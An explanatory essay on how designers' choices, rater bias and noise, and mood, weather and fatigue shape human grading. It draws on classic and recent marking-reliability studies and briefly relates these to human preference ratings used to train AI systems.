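# Can human-designed evaluations be free of their designers' judgements, and what follows for AI trained on human ratings?

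## What would it mean for an evaluation to be free of its designer's judgement?

An evaluation is a procedure that turns a piece of work or behaviour into a verdict on its quality, such as a mark, a rank, a label, or a pass or fail. Examples include school examinations, job interviews, restaurant inspections and the tests that developers run on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People design all of these and score many of them by hand, so their opinions about what counts as good, how severely they tend to mark, and perhaps their mood that day can affect the result. How much these things affect results, and how much of that effect anyone could remove, are old questions in educational testing. They matter more now because companies train AI systems on very large numbers of human verdicts, and anything that affects those verdicts can also affect how the systems behave.

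Testing specialists call the quality that a designer wants to measure, such as writing ability, the construct. A rater is anyone who grades, ranks or labels work, such as a teacher, an examiner or a paid data worker. A rubric is a set of written criteria for what the rater should reward and by how much. Reliability is how far repeated scoring of the same work gives the same result. Validity is how far a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it about the construct. In the *Assessment Glossary* of the American National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), validity always belongs to a particular use of a score, so one test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. A score can also be reliable without being valid. A tape measure gives nearly the same height for a pupil every time, but the pupil's height doesn't show how well they write.

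### From assignment to grade

Suppose an examination board wants to grade fifteen-year-olds on their writing. It gives them forty-five minutes to write an essay on the question "Should the town close its high street to cars?" People make decisions at four points before any pupil receives a grade.

A designer's judgements begin with the choice of what to measure. "Writing ability" could cover argument, grammar, vocabulary, originality or wit, and an exam board has to choose among them. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the methods of social-science measurement to the testing of AI. They describe this step as narrowing a broad, disputed concept into an explicit definition with observable signs. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. Somebody has to pick the groups, and then the patterns of language that count, such as likening people to animals. If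 the list of patterns omits common slurs, the results will omit them too, however careful the counting. Similarly, if a board defines writing ability as clear argument in correct English, pupils get no marks for being funny. Leaving out part of a concept in this way is called construct underrepresentation.

The board also has to choose the tasks, and one essay about traffic has to stand for all the letters, stories and reports that the pupil might write. A bus driver's daughter may have more to say about the high street than a boy from a farm, and a different question might have reversed their marks. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the testing standards of the American Educational Research Association, counts such differences between similar tasks as error, but only if they do not fit the definition of the construct. If the board had wanted to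 measure how well pupils write about transport, the daughter's advantage would not have been error.

The rubric sets out how to score. A board can ask for one overall judgement (holistic scoring) or for separate marks on each dimension that someone then combines (analytic scoring). Analytic scoring still needs someone to choose the weights, although it looks more mechanical. Suppose one essay gets 9 out of 10 for argument and 4 for spelling, and another gets 6 and 8. The first essay wins by 7.5 to 6.6 if argument has 70 per cent of the weight, but with the same marks the second wins by 7.4 to 5.5 if spelling has 70 per cent.

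In the last step, a particular person reads and scores the script. *A review of literature on marking reliability research* (Tisi, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2013), written for Ofqual, the regulator of examinations in England, describes several ways this person can affect the mark. An examiner may be consistently a little harsher than the others. A script may lose marks because it follows several brilliant ones. A pupil's answers to unrelated questions may raise or lower the mark for this one, which is a form of the halo effect, where a general impression of a person influences the scoring of one piece of their work. Tisi and colleagues also accept that low agreement between examiners on essay questions may reflect legitimate differences of opinion rather than mistakes.

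The decisions made before marking begins affect every pupil, and careful marking cannot undo them. Yet Tisi and colleagues note that many people accept the choice of questions as a matter of luck and are much less tolerant of variable marking. These earlier decisions also affect one another. Wallach and colleagues point out that cost and feasibility often lead designers to revise their original definition. For example, a board that finds its examiners cannot agree about originality may drop it from the rubric. Its reliability figures will improve, but it will have changed its definition of good writing.

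### Three kinds of freedom

"Free of human judgement" can mean at least three things, and an evaluation may have one of them without the others.

An evaluation might be called free of judgement if its result does not depend on who scores it. Testers check this by giving the same work to several raters, and they call the agreement between them inter-rater reliability. It might also mean that the result does not depend on the scorer's passing state, so that the same rater would give the same mark whether rested or tired. This is called intra-rater reliability. An evaluation can have either property without the other. A strict examiner who is equally strict every day is consistent over time, but her pupils would get higher marks from a more lenient colleague. If all the examiners in a marking centre become equally lenient before lunch, a script's mark depends on when it is scored but not on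 who scores it.

An evaluation would be free in a third, different sense if its result did not depend on anyone's view of what is worth measuring. A computer that counts spelling mistakes gives the same total no matter who runs it or when. But somebody still decided that spelling should count towards a writing grade, chose the dictionary, and set how many marks to deduct for each mistake.

Measurement outside schools has the same structure. *Scientific Objectivity*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the height of the Eiffel Tower as an example. The figure of 324 metres depends on a standard unit and on conventions about instruments, but not on who measures it. Few people will dispute the conventions for measuring length, but conventions matter more in another of the entry's examples, the consumer-price index. The Nixon administration tied American social security payments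 to the index so that increases would be automatic instead of politically negotiated. This removed the discretion of individual politicians, but the index itself assumes that if a consumer prefers one bundle of goods to another, the preferred bundle is better for her, which is a controversial ethical claim. Anyone can recompute the index and get the same number without testing that assumption.

So an evaluation can have the first two freedoms without the third. Whether any evaluation could have the third is a philosophical question that better scoring would not answer. The first two are matters of degree, and simple mathematics shows how much adding raters can help.

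### Bias, noise and the average of many raters

Scoring errors take two forms, noise and bias. Noise varies between raters or occasions and has no constant direction. Bias pushes scores in one direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, picture teams of five friends at a shooting arcade, each person firing one shot from a shared rifle. One team's shots cluster tightly around the bull's-eye. A biased team's shots are consistently off target, while a noisy team's shots are widely scattered.

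The two forms add up in an exact way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

Suppose the high-street essay deserves 60 marks out of 100, leaving aside how anyone would know. Five examiners give it 58, 62, 64, 66 and 70. Their average is 64, so the bias is 4. The marks deviate from that average by −6, −2, 0, 2 and 6, and the mean of the squared deviations, 16, is the noise variance. The errors, measured from 60, are −2, 2, 4, 6 and 10. The mean of their squares is 32, which is 4² + 16, the square of the bias plus the noise variance. Removing all the noise would therefore reduce the mean squared error here as much as removing all the bias. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, speaking to Evan Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, called the equation completely trivial and extremely important, because people worry about bias and mostly overlook noise.

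Noise is also easier to measure than bias, because measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer. On a target with no bull's-eye, you can still see how scattered the shots are, but you can't tell the biased team from the accurate one. Kahneman recommends a "noise audit", in which an organisation gives the same realistic case to several employees who do interchangeable work and measures how much their answers vary. Executives at one insurance company expected the underwriters' figures to vary by about 10 per cent, but the audit found that they varied by closer to 55 per cent.

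Bias can only be measured against a true mark, and for an essay somebody has to supply one. According to Tisi and colleagues, researchers sometimes use a senior examiner's mark and sometimes the average of several markers. If they treat the average of the five examiners above as the true mark, the examiners' bias falls from 4 to zero by definition, although no mark has changed. Using the senior examiner's mark instead makes one person's taste the standard for everyone else's error. Kahneman's definition of noise, "unwanted variability", also requires someone to decide which variability is unwanted. He does not want all film reviewers to be identical, and a board that regards two readings of an essay as equally legitimate has no obvious reason to call the difference between them noise.

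For the same reason, a high reliability figure should reassure people less than it often does. Testers usually report reliability as a coefficient, where 1 would mean no random error. Tisi and colleagues cite a Dutch rule of thumb that, for high-stakes tests, a coefficient above 0.9 is good and one below 0.8 is insufficient. But the coefficient captures only random error, so examiners who all overrate long words to the same degree could still reach 0.95.

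The standard remedy for noise is to average several raters. If each rater's error has variance s² and the errors are independent, the average of n raters has an error variance of s²/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Raters are seldom fully independent, though. They attend the same training, study the same sample scripts and went to similar schools. Let r be the correlation between any two raters' errors, from 0, where one rater's error gives no clue to another's, up to 1, where all of them err alike. The variance of their sum then contains n terms of s², one for each rater, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of different raters. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

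(s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r)

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) applies the same formula to people who compare the answers of AI systems. With s = 1 and 25 raters, the variance of the raters' average is 0.04 if their errors are independent. Even a correlation of r = 0.2 between their errors raises it to 0.04 × 5.8, or about 0.23.

| Number of raters | Variance if r = 0 | Variance if r = 0.2 | Equivalent number of independent raters if r = 0.2 |
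|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| No limit | approaches 0 | approaches 0.2 | approaches 5 |

The variance never falls below 0.2, however many raters the board hires, because it equals rs² + (1 − r)s²/n and only the second term shrinks as n grows. The last column is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which can never exceed 1/r, a ceiling that *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies to repeated ratings by language models. A correlation of 0.2 is plausible. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten language models acting as graders had errors with an average correlation of 0.206, which made them worth about 3.5 independent graders. Correlation can matter less among human votes. Lee checked votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two AI answers,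 and found that correlation among votes on the same prompt barely inflated the variance. However, few votes there share a prompt, so the check could not detect a taste that visitors share across all prompts.

Correlated error is harder to see than an overall lean. If all 25 examiners learned from the same trainer to admire short sentences, they will give a few extra marks to essays with short sentences and a few less to essays with long ones. These gains and losses may cancel over the whole year group, so nobody finds an overall bias. But a pupil who writes long sentences loses marks from all 25, so the shared taste acts as a bias against her. Any lean common to all the essays also adds its full square to the error, however many raters there are.

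Shared error also makes agreement look higher than it is. Tisi and colleagues report that if a second examiner can see the first one's marks and comments, those annotations bias the second marking and the study overestimates how far the two agree. Design can also reduce shared error. When one slightly harsh examiner marks a whole paper, the harshness adds up across questions. If the board sends each question to a different examiner, the errors are unrelated and tend to cancel. But those examiners still use the same rubric, so splitting up the paper doesn't correct faults in the rubric.

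### Where AI systems meet human evaluation

People evaluate AI systems both during and after training. In the simplest form of training, people label examples ("this comment is abusive", "this photograph shows a dog") and a model learns to reproduce the labels on new material. For chat systems, a rater reads a prompt and two answers and records which answer is better, which produces a preference label. The developer uses many such labels to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers raters will prefer and scores any answer. The developer then adjusts the chat system so that its answers score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model takes the raters' place, scoring far more answers than they could read. After training, developers compare the system with others on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring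 rule. The four decisions behind the school essay come up again at each stage: someone defines "helpful", someone picks the prompts, someone sets the scoring rule (including how to treat ties, which Lee discards), and a rater chooses an answer.

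## How far do graders disagree about the same work?

Grade records alone cannot show how much graders disagree. In the early 1900s, a philosophy professor at the University of Missouri gave A's to 55 per cent of his students, while a chemistry professor gave them to 1 per cent. The philosopher may have graded more generously or had better students. Researchers have to give the same work to many graders to separate these explanations.

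### One script, many teachers

In 1912, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of two English examination scripts to 200 American high schools and analysed the marks of 142 teachers, who used a 100-point scale. One script got marks from 64 to 98 and the other from 50 to 98. Marks varied even more in mathematics, where people might have expected them to be reliable. In Starch and Elliott's 1913 study, more than a hundred teachers marked the same geometry script, and their marks ran from 28 to 92. Seventy history teachers gave a history script marks from 43 to 90. Half of the English teachers marked within 4 or 5 points of the middle mark, but in geometry and history the range that included half the teachers extended more than 7 points either side.

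Starch and Elliott suggested that the certainty of mathematics might add to the spread of marks. A step in a proof is plainly right or wrong, so a strict marker has less reason to give the pupil the benefit of the doubt, while a lenient marker can still give credit for a sensible method. The teachers could agree about where the pupil made a mistake and still disagree about how many marks to deduct for it.

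Almost a century later, an English teacher repeated the English study in a single American school district. The teachers in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) had all been trained for at least two days in the same method of assessing writing, which covers traits such as ideas, organisation and word choice. Each teacher had to turn the traits into a 100-point rubric and mark the same essay. Among the 73 who gave a mark out of 100, the marks ranged from 50 to 96. On the district's scale, ten of them gave an A, 18 a B, 30 a C, nine a D and six an F. Two of these teachers picked at random would agree on the letter about 26 per cent of the time.

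The essay argued that abortion should be illegal, and Brimi accepts that the teachers' own views may have widened the spread. The teachers also chose their own weights for the traits, so the study doesn't show how much graders disagree when they all use the same rubric. The training evidently hadn't changed some teachers' firm ideas about writing. Several took marks off because the thesis came late in the essay, though Brimi considers a late thesis a sound technique for a controversial subject. One teacher failed the essay mainly because it used "you".

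Ranges like these can also mislead, because they depend on the two most extreme graders and grow as more graders take part. The standard deviation of Brimi's marks, a measure of their typical distance from the average, was 9.6. If marks follow a bell curve with that spread, the marks of 73 graders will span about 46 points on average, as these did, but those of five graders will span only about 22. When one teacher grades an essay, the typical error is closer to 10 points than 46, which is still enough to move the essay from the middle of the C range to a B or a D.

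To find out where the disagreement came from, Starch asked ten instructors in one university department to mark the same ten English scripts. Their marks differed from each script's mean by an average of 5.3 points, almost the same as the 5.4 he had found among teachers from different schools, so differences between schools explained very little. Some instructors were harsher than others, and one averaged 13 points below the group. But when Starch adjusted everyone's marks for overall severity, the average deviation only fell to 4.3.

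Starch also had instructors mark their own scripts again without seeing their earlier marks. They differed from themselves by 2.2 points on average, or 1.75 after he allowed for a general shift in severity between the two occasions. He subtracted 1.75 from 4.3 and attributed the remaining 2.55 points to instructors giving different weight to the same faults and merits. Average deviations don't strictly subtract this way. If the causes are independent, the squares of the deviations add, and subtracting squares gives about 3.9, which suggests that differences in weighting matter even more than Starch estimated.

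Later evidence on regrading showed teachers to be less consistent. In 1930 Walter Eells had 61 teachers grade the same answers twice, eleven weeks apart, and concluded that a teacher's two grades for the same answer differed about as much as grades from different teachers. Mood and the order of the scripts may explain part of that variation, but a teacher could also have been undecided between two reasonable marks.

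### Trained examiners and the definitive mark

Public examinations add a shared mark scheme and training in how to apply it, which can greatly increase agreement, especially in mathematics. A letter to the editor of *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine* describes a check on the American College Entrance Examination Board's papers of June 1921. Pairs of readers independently marked 413 algebra papers and 396 geometry papers, and their marks correlated at 0.986 for algebra and 0.956 for geometry. Correlations this high show that the two readers put the papers in nearly the same order at nearly the same spacing, but not that they gave the same marks. If one reader had marked every paper ten points lower than the other, their marks would still have correlated perfectly.

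Ofqual, England's exam regulator, uses a measure that does detect such differences. Examiners in England mark many papers on screen. Senior examiners choose some real answers in advance and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The exam boards mix these answers, called seed items, into an examiner's normal allocation, typically about one in every twenty. The examiner doesn't know which answers are seeds and can't see the definitive marks. If the examiner's marks differ too much from the definitive ones, the board can offer guidance, require retraining or stop the examiner from marking.

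In *Marking consistency metrics*, a report for Ofqual, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used these checks to estimate the probability that a candidate receives the definitive grade, which is the grade the definitive marks would give. Their data were 16.4 million marking events from summer 2017, nearly all of them from seeds. For each question, they calculated the mean and variance of the difference between examiners' marks and the definitive mark. They added the means and the variances over all the questions in a qualification, treating errors on different questions as independent. They then assumed that the total error follows a bell curve and calculated, for each possible total, the chance that ordinary marking would give the same grade as the definitive marks. They averaged these chances over all the candidates to get the overall probability.

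Suppose a script has a definitive mark of 60, the grade boundary is 58, and marking errors follow a bell curve with average zero and a standard deviation of 4. The boundary is half a standard deviation below the definitive mark, so the candidate has about a 31 per cent chance of getting the lower grade, even if no marker makes a blunder. For a script with a definitive mark of 66, the chance is about 2 per cent.

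The next boundary up matters too. If it is at 68, the script worth 60 has a 67 per cent chance of its definitive grade. If it is at 64 and the marking is unchanged, the chance falls to 53 per cent, because some examiners will now place the script a grade too high. As Rhead and colleagues point out, narrower grades reduce the probability even when examiners are just as consistent, so the statistic depends on the design of the examination as well as on the people marking it.

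In their results, the chance of getting the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, the chance of getting either that grade or one next to it was above 0.95. So close to half the candidates in the English qualification would get a different grade from the definitive one, usually one grade away. That may still matter a lot to a candidate who needs a particular grade for a university place.

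Seeds may also make marking look more consistent than it is, because boards prefer answers that fit the mark scheme fairly clearly. In *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues avoided this by drawing 100 scripts from each of 23 examination papers and asking up to eight examiners to mark all of them. Where they could compare the two methods, the spread in marks was about 36 per cent larger than the seeds had suggested, although papers that were more consistent by one method were also more consistent by the other. Holmes and colleagues think the examiners may have been less careful because they knew that no pupil's grade depended on their marks, so the true spread in live marking probably lies between the two estimates.

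Examiners disagreed much more in some subjects than in others. In mathematics papers for GCSE, the examinations that pupils in England take at about sixteen, the differences between examiners' marks and the principal examiner's had a standard deviation of about 2 per cent of the maximum mark. In history papers at AS level, usually taken a year or so later, it was between 10 and 15 per cent. We therefore can't infer much about mathematics itself from the widely varying marks given to the geometry script of 1913. Once a board has decided how much each step is worth, examiners hardly disagree. A mark scheme for a history essay can't list the good answers in the same way, so the examiner has to judge how well an argument fits a general description.

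### A judgement used as the right answer

All these figures measure how far a grader's mark is from a mark that somebody chose. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers*, an article from Cambridge Assessment, describes the assumption behind the system as a hierarchy in which the most senior examiner defines the best way to mark. Training passes that examiner's approach down to the others, and monitoring checks how closely they follow it. A board has good practical reasons for this, since it must settle on a standard before marking begins. But a junior examiner who understands an unusual essay better than the principal examiner then counts as inconsistent.

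In the study by Holmes and colleagues, the other five examiners on one AS history paper gave marks that averaged 11 per cent of the maximum mark above the principal examiner's. On a GCSE English literature paper, the others were about 6 per cent harsher than the principal examiner. The groups may have misunderstood the standard, but Holmes and colleagues also allow that the principal examiners' own standards may have drifted in the eight months or so since the real examination. When they compared the examiners' marks with the median of all the examiners' marks instead of the principal examiner's, the difference almost disappeared, but only because they were now comparing the group with itself.

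The principal examiners also rated their colleagues' marking at the end of the study, and the researchers left out anyone rated "problematic". The totals in their report show that this excluded 24 of 173 examiners, including four of the eight on one AS English literature paper. Some of the 24 were surely poor markers, but others may have held a different, defensible view of the essays. Removing them makes examiners appear to agree more than they do.

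Ofqual's researchers accept that some answers have more than one legitimate mark. The boards' systems record only one, so Rhead and colleagues call their comparison "relatively stringent" and say that the probabilities would be somewhat higher if they could count other legitimate marks as correct. This is a fair defence of the examiners, but it helps the candidate less. An article in FE News describes a script that received 65 marks and a grade B, but which other examiners could properly have given an A. If the school asks for a review, the reviewer will find no error and the B will stand. According to the article, Ofqual holds that raising a mark that was already appropriate would give some pupils an unfair second chance.

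Calling both marks legitimate changes the statistic, but the grade still depends on which examiner marked the script. Both sides can accept the same numbers and still disagree about whether candidates are entitled to a reasonable mark or to the mark that any other examiner would have given. An English literature examination that asks for long essays can't fully guarantee that every examiner would give the same mark.

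More recent official statements do little to settle how far graders disagree. In reply to an MP's question, Ofqual (2025) cited its published research to argue that marking is generally good and comparable with that in other countries. SecEd's *Exam marking consistency Ofqual must publish data* criticises the tables Ofqual released for the summer 2024 examinations for leaving out the probability of receiving the definitive grade. Ofqual does publish yearly figures on grades changed after a review, which Sherwood discusses in *What Ofqual’s new exam data reveals about grading errors* (2025). But these figures can't replace the missing probability, because schools request reviews for only some scripts and reviewers leave the original mark unchanged if they find it legitimate. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) rules out AI as the sole marker because the regulations require human judgement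 in marking decisions, though Ofqual considers AI promising for checking human markers.

Another approach is to compare two independent verdicts without calling either correct. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, did this in 2014, when they sent 166 submitted papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26 per cent. Most submissions are rejected, and most of the agreement was on the 101 papers that both committees turned down. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23 per cent. Many acceptances therefore depended on which reviewers a paper happened to get, though we can't tell from these figures which committee was right, or whether there was a right answer for papers of middling quality.

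### What double marking and statistical correction repair

The obvious remedy is to have two people mark each script and average their marks. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation in the example above falls from 4 to 2.8, and the chance of the lower grade falls from 31 to 24 per cent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the chance falls only to 26 per cent. Double marking therefore helps, but it doubles the work and still leaves about a quarter of such candidates with the lower grade.

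Boards that double-mark a sample of answers don't always average the two marks. In one procedure described by Rhead and colleagues, the candidate gets the higher mark unless the two differ by more than an agreed amount. If we ignore that limit, the script worth 60 has only about a 10 per cent chance of the lower grade. But a script worth 56 has a 52 per cent chance of reaching the higher grade, up from 31 per cent with one marker, and marks rise by more than 2 points on average. The procedure reduces noise but makes marking more lenient. In another procedure, the second marker is a senior examiner whose mark always stands. This may correct a bad first mark, but the result still depends on one person.

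Statistical correction can deal with examiners who are consistently severe or lenient. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the ability of each pupil, the difficulty of each task and the severity of each rater together. Its central equation gives the odds that a rater awards score k instead of the score just below it:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = ability − difficulty − severity − threshold(k)

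P(k) is the probability of score k, and the threshold describes how hard it is in general to move up to that score. Suppose an average rater is equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4. For a rater whose severity is one unit higher, the odds of a 4 against a 3 fall from 1 to about 0.37, so if this rater gives one of those two scores, the chance of a 4 is 27 per cent instead of 50. Once the model has estimated a rater's severity, it can adjust the pupil's result to allow for it. Estimating severity requires some overlap in the pupils that raters mark. If one rater marks only the pupils of one school and no one else marks them, nobody can tell from the scores whether the rater was harsh or the pupils were weak.

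Correcting for severity can leave much of the disagreement in place. Starch's ten instructors gave one script marks from 20 to 68. The instructor who gave it 20 marked 5 points below the group on average, so a simple adjustment for severity raises that mark to 25. Adjusting the other marks in the same way leaves a range from 25 to about 64. This instructor was a little strict in general but extremely strict about this script, and a single adjustment for severity can't correct for both. Holmes and colleagues found a similar result with modern examination data. When they simulated splitting each script among several examiners, which evens out severity, the spread fell by only about 10 per cent.

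A board could also ask examiners which of two essays is better instead of asking for marks. An examiner's severity then no longer matters, because it affects both essays equally. *Opportunities for improving quality of marking*, a summary of research for Ofqual, reports that paired comparison, direct ranking and ordinary marking produced very similar rank orders. But a taste that most examiners share, such as a liking for long essays, would affect all three methods alike.

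The Rasch model also cannot detect a taste that all the raters share, because it compares raters only with one another. More training can strengthen a shared taste, because it teaches raters to apply the same convention whether or not that convention is good.

Brimi recounts a case that the researcher Elizabeth Kahn described in 2000. To show that their grading was reliable and unbiased, fifteen English teachers at an American high school wrote a common rubric and regularly exchanged essays so that nobody graded their own pupils' work. But Kahn found that the rubric mostly rewarded pupils for keeping to a rigid five-paragraph form and gave much less weight to how persuasive the essay was. A pupil who made an excellent argument in four paragraphs could have lost marks from all fifteen teachers, and their agreement would not have revealed the problem.

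## Do mood, fatigue and prior opinion change a grade?

When teachers regrade the same answers and change their marks, the difference must come from the teachers or their circumstances. They may have been more tired or in a worse mood, or they may have learned something about the pupil in the meantime. Regrading studies can't separate these causes, but they do put a limit on how much mood and tiredness can matter. Starch's instructors changed their marks by an average of 2.2 points out of 100, so ordinary changes in mood and tiredness probably didn't have a much larger effect than that. Eells's teachers were far less consistent, so the effect on their marks could have been larger. Regrading doesn't limit how much a settled opinion of a pupil can matter, because a teacher who admires her in March will probably still admire her in June and give her the same inflated mark twice.

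To measure how mood, fatigue or prior opinion affects a grade, researchers have to vary one of them while the graded work stays the same, or find a setting where this happens by chance.

### Happy and sad graders

An article from ASCD, an American organisation for educators, describes an experiment that Brackett and colleagues published in 2013. One group of middle school teachers spent five minutes writing about a bad memory, and another group wrote about a good one. All of them then graded the same seventh-grade essay for creativity, structure, spelling and punctuation, vocabulary and overall quality. The happier group's ratings were about a full grade higher. Only 14 per cent of the teachers thought the exercise had affected their grading, but none of them could compare their grade with the one they would have given in the other mood.

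Brackett and colleagues presented this as initial evidence, and the effect is large enough to call for caution. The teachers in Brimi's study typically differed from the average mark by about a letter grade. If the result is right, five minutes of writing about a memory affected grades roughly as much as all the differences in training, taste and severity between teachers.

Schwab (2022), in *Faculty and Teacher Emotions in Different Contexts*, describes earlier results on mood and grading as mixed. Her own experiment used an emotion that the work itself provokes. She asked 73 student teachers to grade two essays of similar quality, one in good handwriting and one in bad. They graded the neater essay 0.32 better, about a third of a letter grade. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.61, so the true effect could be almost zero or nearly twice the estimate.

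The student teachers also enjoyed the neat essay more and felt less angry while grading it. Schwab concludes that handwriting affected the grade through these emotions. Boredom played no part, because the handwriting didn't change how bored they were. But she varied only the handwriting, not the anger, and her estimates are hard to take literally. The effect through anger alone was 0.44, which is more than the whole effect of 0.32, so the other effects of neat handwriting would have had to lower the grade overall. It seems at least as likely that a page that was hard to read caused both the anger and the low grade. If so, having pupils type their essays would help more than improving their teachers' moods.

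Bad moods are probably common during grading, whether or not they change the grades. In another of Schwab's studies, 1,226 American academics reported less enjoyment and more boredom when grading than when teaching or doing research.

### Weather as a stand-in for mood

Outside the laboratory, researchers have used the weather as a proxy for mood, since it does not depend on whose work is being graded. In *Clouds Make Nerds Look Good*, Simonsohn matched 682 university applications with the cloud cover on the days when admissions staff reviewed them. Two reviewers read each application on different days, and the cloud cover differed between the two readings for about 80 per cent of applicants. Simonsohn could therefore compare two recommendations about the same person.

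Simonsohn found that clouds affected which applicants the reviewers recommended, but not how many. The reviewers gave more weight to academic ratings on cloudy days and to social qualities, such as leadership, on sunny days. For an applicant with 3.5 out of 4 for academic work, 2 for social qualities and no special considerations such as outstanding athletic ability, his fitted weights imply about a 54 per cent chance of a favourable recommendation on a cloudy day and 30 per cent on a sunny one. For an applicant with 2.8 for academic work and 3 for social qualities, the chance is 51 per cent on a cloudy day and 63 per cent on a sunny one. These figures are rough because the sunny-day weights come from only 261 of the 1,364 recommendations.

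People usually quote the result that cloud cover can change an applicant's chances by up to 11.9 percentage points. This is the average difference between a completely clear and a completely overcast sky, counting gains and losses alike. For a more ordinary difference of one standard deviation in cloud cover, the average change was 2.7 points. Because losses count the same as gains, the average would be positive even if the weights differed only by chance, but Simonsohn's statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. To check for a seasonal pattern, he also tested cloud cover on the same calendar dates in the previous four years. It didn't predict the recommendations, and adding it to the analysis hardly changed his result.

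But nobody measured the reviewers' moods. Reviewers didn't recommend fewer applicants on cloudy days, as they would have if gloom simply made them harsher. One of Simonsohn's explanations doesn't involve mood. People associate cloudy days with reading and studying, so clouds may bring academic matters to mind.

He chose cloud cover partly because earlier research had linked sunshine to happiness. In the most famous example, a 1983 study by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, a research assistant telephoned students at the University of Illinois on sunny or rainy spring days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Students reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but only if the caller hadn't drawn their attention to the weather. Schwarz and Clore inferred that people treat their current mood as information about their lives unless something reminds them where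 the mood came from. A grader might likewise mistake her bad mood for a fault in the essay.

In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) explains why he no longer believes the weather result. Other researchers matched about 90,000 answers from an Australian household survey with weather records and found essentially no effect. A study of one million Americans also found none. The original effect was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who had married in the past year and people who had lost a spouse.

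The surveys differed from the 1983 study in ways that might matter. Schwarz and Clore had picked striking days, such as the first sunshine after a long grey spell, while the Australian survey covered the whole year. Simonsohn replies that the original difference came from the rainy days, which fell several days into a wet period and so resembled the days before them. The American researchers also looked at unseasonable weather and found no larger effect. Schwarz objected that his study was about mistaking the source of a mood, and that the later surveys hadn't measured mood. Simonsohn accepts that the failure to replicate doesn't refute the theory that people use mood as information, but he thinks it weakens the case for using weather to study mood, because weather's effect on mood is tiny. If clouds did alter the admissions decisions, they probably did so other than by changing mood.

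### Position in the pile

Tiredness is easier to study, because computers record when a grader finishes each piece of work. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) uses records from a large American public university. Canvas is a website where students submit coursework and teachers grade it, and by default it lists submissions in alphabetical order of surname. Pei and colleagues began with 30 million records of human grading from 2014 to 2022, removed unsuitable ones such as attendance marks, and used about 4.4 million in their main analysis.

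The researchers expressed each score relative to the average for its assignment, so that a hard assignment wouldn't look like harsh grading. Their statistical model included a grader fixed effect, which gives each grader a separate baseline to remove any constant severity. It also controlled for students' previous grades, sex, ethnicity and other characteristics. Scores fell steadily along the grading queue, and work in positions 51 to 60 scored about 0.21 standard deviations lower than work in the first ten.

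| Position in queue | Score compared with first ten (standard deviations) | Share of submissions, surnames A–E | Share of submissions, surnames U–Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 66% | 25% |
| 11–20 | −0.05 | 20% | 34% |
| 21–30 | −0.08 | 8% | 19% |
| 31–40 | −0.11 | 4% | 12% |
| 41–50 | −0.15 | 2% | 7% |
| 51–60 | −0.21 | 1% | 3% |

Students with surnames late in the alphabet are more often graded later, so we would expect them to lose marks. Comparing average scores by surname wouldn't reveal this, because students with surnames from U to Z had the highest averages and also differed from the others in background. Pei and colleagues therefore compared each group's scores in alphabetical queues with the same group's scores in queues the grader had worked through out of order. In alphabetical queues, students from A to E scored 0.016 standard deviations higher and students from U to Z scored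 0.017 lower.

The paper's text gives shifts of about 0.15, roughly ten times larger, but its results table and graph both show the smaller figures. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2024) reports the shifts as 0.3 points out of 100 in each direction, a gap of 0.6 points. This fits the smaller figures if marks have a standard deviation of about 19 points. The larger figure would require a standard deviation of only 2 points, which is hard to believe for coursework across a whole university.

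The surname gap also helps check whether position in the queue affects grades. Weighting the scores in the table by each group's shares gives an expected gap of about 0.04 standard deviations. The gap should be somewhat larger in strictly alphabetical queues, because the shares cover queues of every kind. The measured gap was 0.033. Position therefore seems to affect grades, but part of the fall in scores along the queue may have other causes, such as graders leaving weak work until the end.

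About 5 per cent of the graders worked from Z to A, and for them the surname gap reversed. A prejudice against particular surnames would not have reversed, so this is good evidence that position in the grading order causes the gap.

It's less clear that fatigue is the reason. Graders might get stricter because they become better at spotting mistakes. Pei and colleagues argue against this because students complained more about work graded later in the queue, even allowing for their scores. There were about 3 more regrade requests per 1,000 submissions in positions 51 to 60 than in the first ten. But the researchers determined each submission's position from the latest change to its grade, so a submission moved towards the end of the queue if a student complained and the grader revised the mark. Some complaints may therefore have caused the late position. The surname comparison avoids much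 of this problem, but the rise in regrade requests from students with surnames from U to Z was too small to distinguish from chance. Pei told the university that he and his colleagues "kind of suspect" fatigue, and the paper calls for laboratory experiments to find the mechanism. It was still under review at the journal *Management Science* in April 2024.

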